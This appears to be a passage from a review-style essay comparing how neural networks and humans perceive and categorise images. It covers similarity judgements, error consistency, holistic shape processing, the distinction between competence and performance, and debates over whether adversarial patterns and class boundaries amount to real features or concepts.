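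Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2023), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, used such tasks to compare many networks with people. A network's size and design made almost no difference to agreement, while the training data and objective mattered much more. Networks represented some human concepts well, such as food and animals, and others poorly, such as objects related to royalty or sport.

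They also found that a simple linear transformation, which stretches, rotates and mixes the dimensions of the vectors, made the networks' judgements substantially more human-like. The researchers fitted it to one set of human judgements, and it also improved agreement with two others. So the networks' activations already contained part of the human similarity structure, but with the wrong weights. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained a model to imitate human judgements and used it to adjust large image networks. The adjusted networks matched human judgements more closely and performed better on unfamiliar data.

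The most recent results depend heavily on the type of model. Athreya and Malladi gave the odd-one-out task to the same 45 models, using photographs of objects from a collection called THINGS. Ten of the 23 commercial models did better than the best image network. None of the seven open vision-language models did better than always picking the same position would. The image networks inside such models can contain much more information about which objects are similar than the written answers show, so a poor answer doesn't prove that the information is missing.

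Agreement with people on one kind of similarity also doesn't reliably predict agreement on another. CLIP had the most human-like judgements of objects among the image networks, but was unremarkable at picking the odd one out of three coloured marks. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, was the best image network on colours but only average on objects. The rank correlations between models' scores on the study's four tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

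A network whose activations resemble the brain's does not necessarily make the same errors as people. CORnet-S was designed to have activations like those in the primate visual system, and it scored very well on a benchmark of that resemblance. But its error consistency with people on cue-conflict images was 0.066, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50's, while its error consistency with the ResNet-50 was 0.711. Jiang and colleagues used network features to predict activity in the visual cortex of eight people looking at photographs. When they blurred or distorted the photographs given to the networks, the predictions worsened less for vision transformers than for convolutional networks. This shows which features stay informative about the brain's response, but not whether networks use them to make decisions as people do.

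### Same parts, different object

Shape bias scores don't measure whether a network can recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pictures whose pieces show one kind of object in one arrangement and a different kind in another.

A network gets credit only when it recognises both pictures in a pair. A network that uses the pieces but ignores their positions would tend to give both pictures the same label, so it could get at most one right. As expected, a patch-based BagNet performed at chance. Scores varied widely across the 86 networks, and the highest came from vision transformers trained without labels or with text, including DINOv2, SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP. Their performance collapsed when the researchers prevented distant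 patches from exchanging information, which is good evidence that these networks combine parts across the whole image.

Some modern networks therefore have an ability that Baker and colleagues could not find in AlexNet and VGG-19. The result mainly concerns which labels networks assign and which changes to an image they ignore. A network that passes the test, like a person, does not treat two arrangements of the same parts as equivalent, but it may not make the same mistakes as people. In Athreya and Malladi's silhouette experiment, SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP2, was more accurate than people, but its pattern of errors had little in common with theirs.

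### Different conditions or different abilities?

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from psychology and linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. Someone who misreads a word in dim light can still read. Similarly, a person can't see a change of one brightness level, while a network receives it as an exact number, so a difference in their answers may come from these unequal conditions and not from different ways of recognising objects. Firestone argues for giving machines human limitations, or people the machines' limitations, before comparing them. His experiments with Zhou, in which people had to choose labels for fooling images, follow this approach.

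*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an experiment by Ullman and colleagues, who shrank or blurred parts of photographs until most people no longer recognised the object. People's accuracy fell by 0.71 on average at the last step, while the accuracy of machine vision algorithms fell by only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features that the algorithms lack. But they had chosen the crops by finding the point where people failed. When other researchers chose crops by finding the point where a network failed, the network's accuracy fell sharply and people's fell little. The size of the drop evidently depended on whether the crops were chosen using people's failures or the network's.

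Firestone's argument applies most directly to mistakes and to labels for strange images. A difference in performance is not enough to infer a difference in competence, but that doesn't mean the competence is the same. The argument is harder to apply to metamers. People might fail to recognise a metamer because their eyes miss fine detail, but that cannot explain why other networks, which receive the same pixels, fail too. The error consistency experiments already follow part of Firestone's advice by showing people each image only briefly, and the gap between people and networks remained in 2021 under those conditions.

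### Are hidden patterns real?

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner (2020) asks whether predictive patterns that people cannot see, such as those Ilyas and colleagues isolated, are properties that science could reliably study or artefacts of how deep networks process images.

People cannot see X-rays or ultraviolet markings on flowers, so a pattern that is invisible to them could still be a real feature of the world. A useful pattern could also be an artefact. Lens flare in a photograph comes from the camera, but it carries information about where the sun was. A person who took the bright spots for objects in the scene would be wrong, but someone who understands the lens can still use them. On this view, a network's hidden pattern could be both useful and an artefact, and researchers would need to know how it arises before they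 could safely rely on it.

The evidence is mixed. The patterns carried over to a separately collected test set, so they are probably not just accidents of one set of images. But they were of little use to models trained in other ways, as one would expect if the patterns depended on how classifiers process images.

Buckner's question is mainly about invariances. If the patterns are real properties of lions, a network that responds to them distinguishes images that people wrongly treat as equivalent, and part of the mismatch is due to the limits of human vision. If they are artefacts, the network is separating images whose differences are irrelevant to being a lion. The mismatch exists in either case, and neither answer settles whether networks and people judge the same objects to be similar.

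### A boundary or a concept?

Nguyen and colleagues explain fooling images by proposing that classifiers learn boundaries between classes. Some researchers go further and conclude that a network's class "lion" is only the region of possible images in which the lion logit is the highest. They argue that someone with the concept of a lion can also tell that static is not a lion, which the boundary alone does not let a network do.

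Dujmović and colleagues report that the network could use the features in a fooling image to pick out one of 1,000 classes, whereas people could use them only to narrow the choice to a group of classes.

The boundary view is most convincing about invariances. A network can give static and a photograph the same confident label, but people would not accept the two as equivalent. Metamers strengthen the case because they show a mismatch in the network's internal representations as well as in its labels. The view is less convincing as an account of everything a network has learned. Separating lions from tigers doesn't require a network to represent lions as more similar to tigers than to teapots, but the odd-one-out results show that networks often do.

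Whether a network has the concept of a lion depends on what having a concept requires. If it requires rejecting things that are not lions, an ordinary classifier doesn't have the concept, because "not a lion" isn't one of its labels. If it requires relating lions to other animals roughly as people do, many networks partly have it, and a linear adjustment brings some of them closer. A useful experiment would apply that adjustment to a network and then measure its confidence on newly evolved static. Continued high confidence would suggest that human-like relations between objects are not enough to make a network reject images that contain none of those objects.
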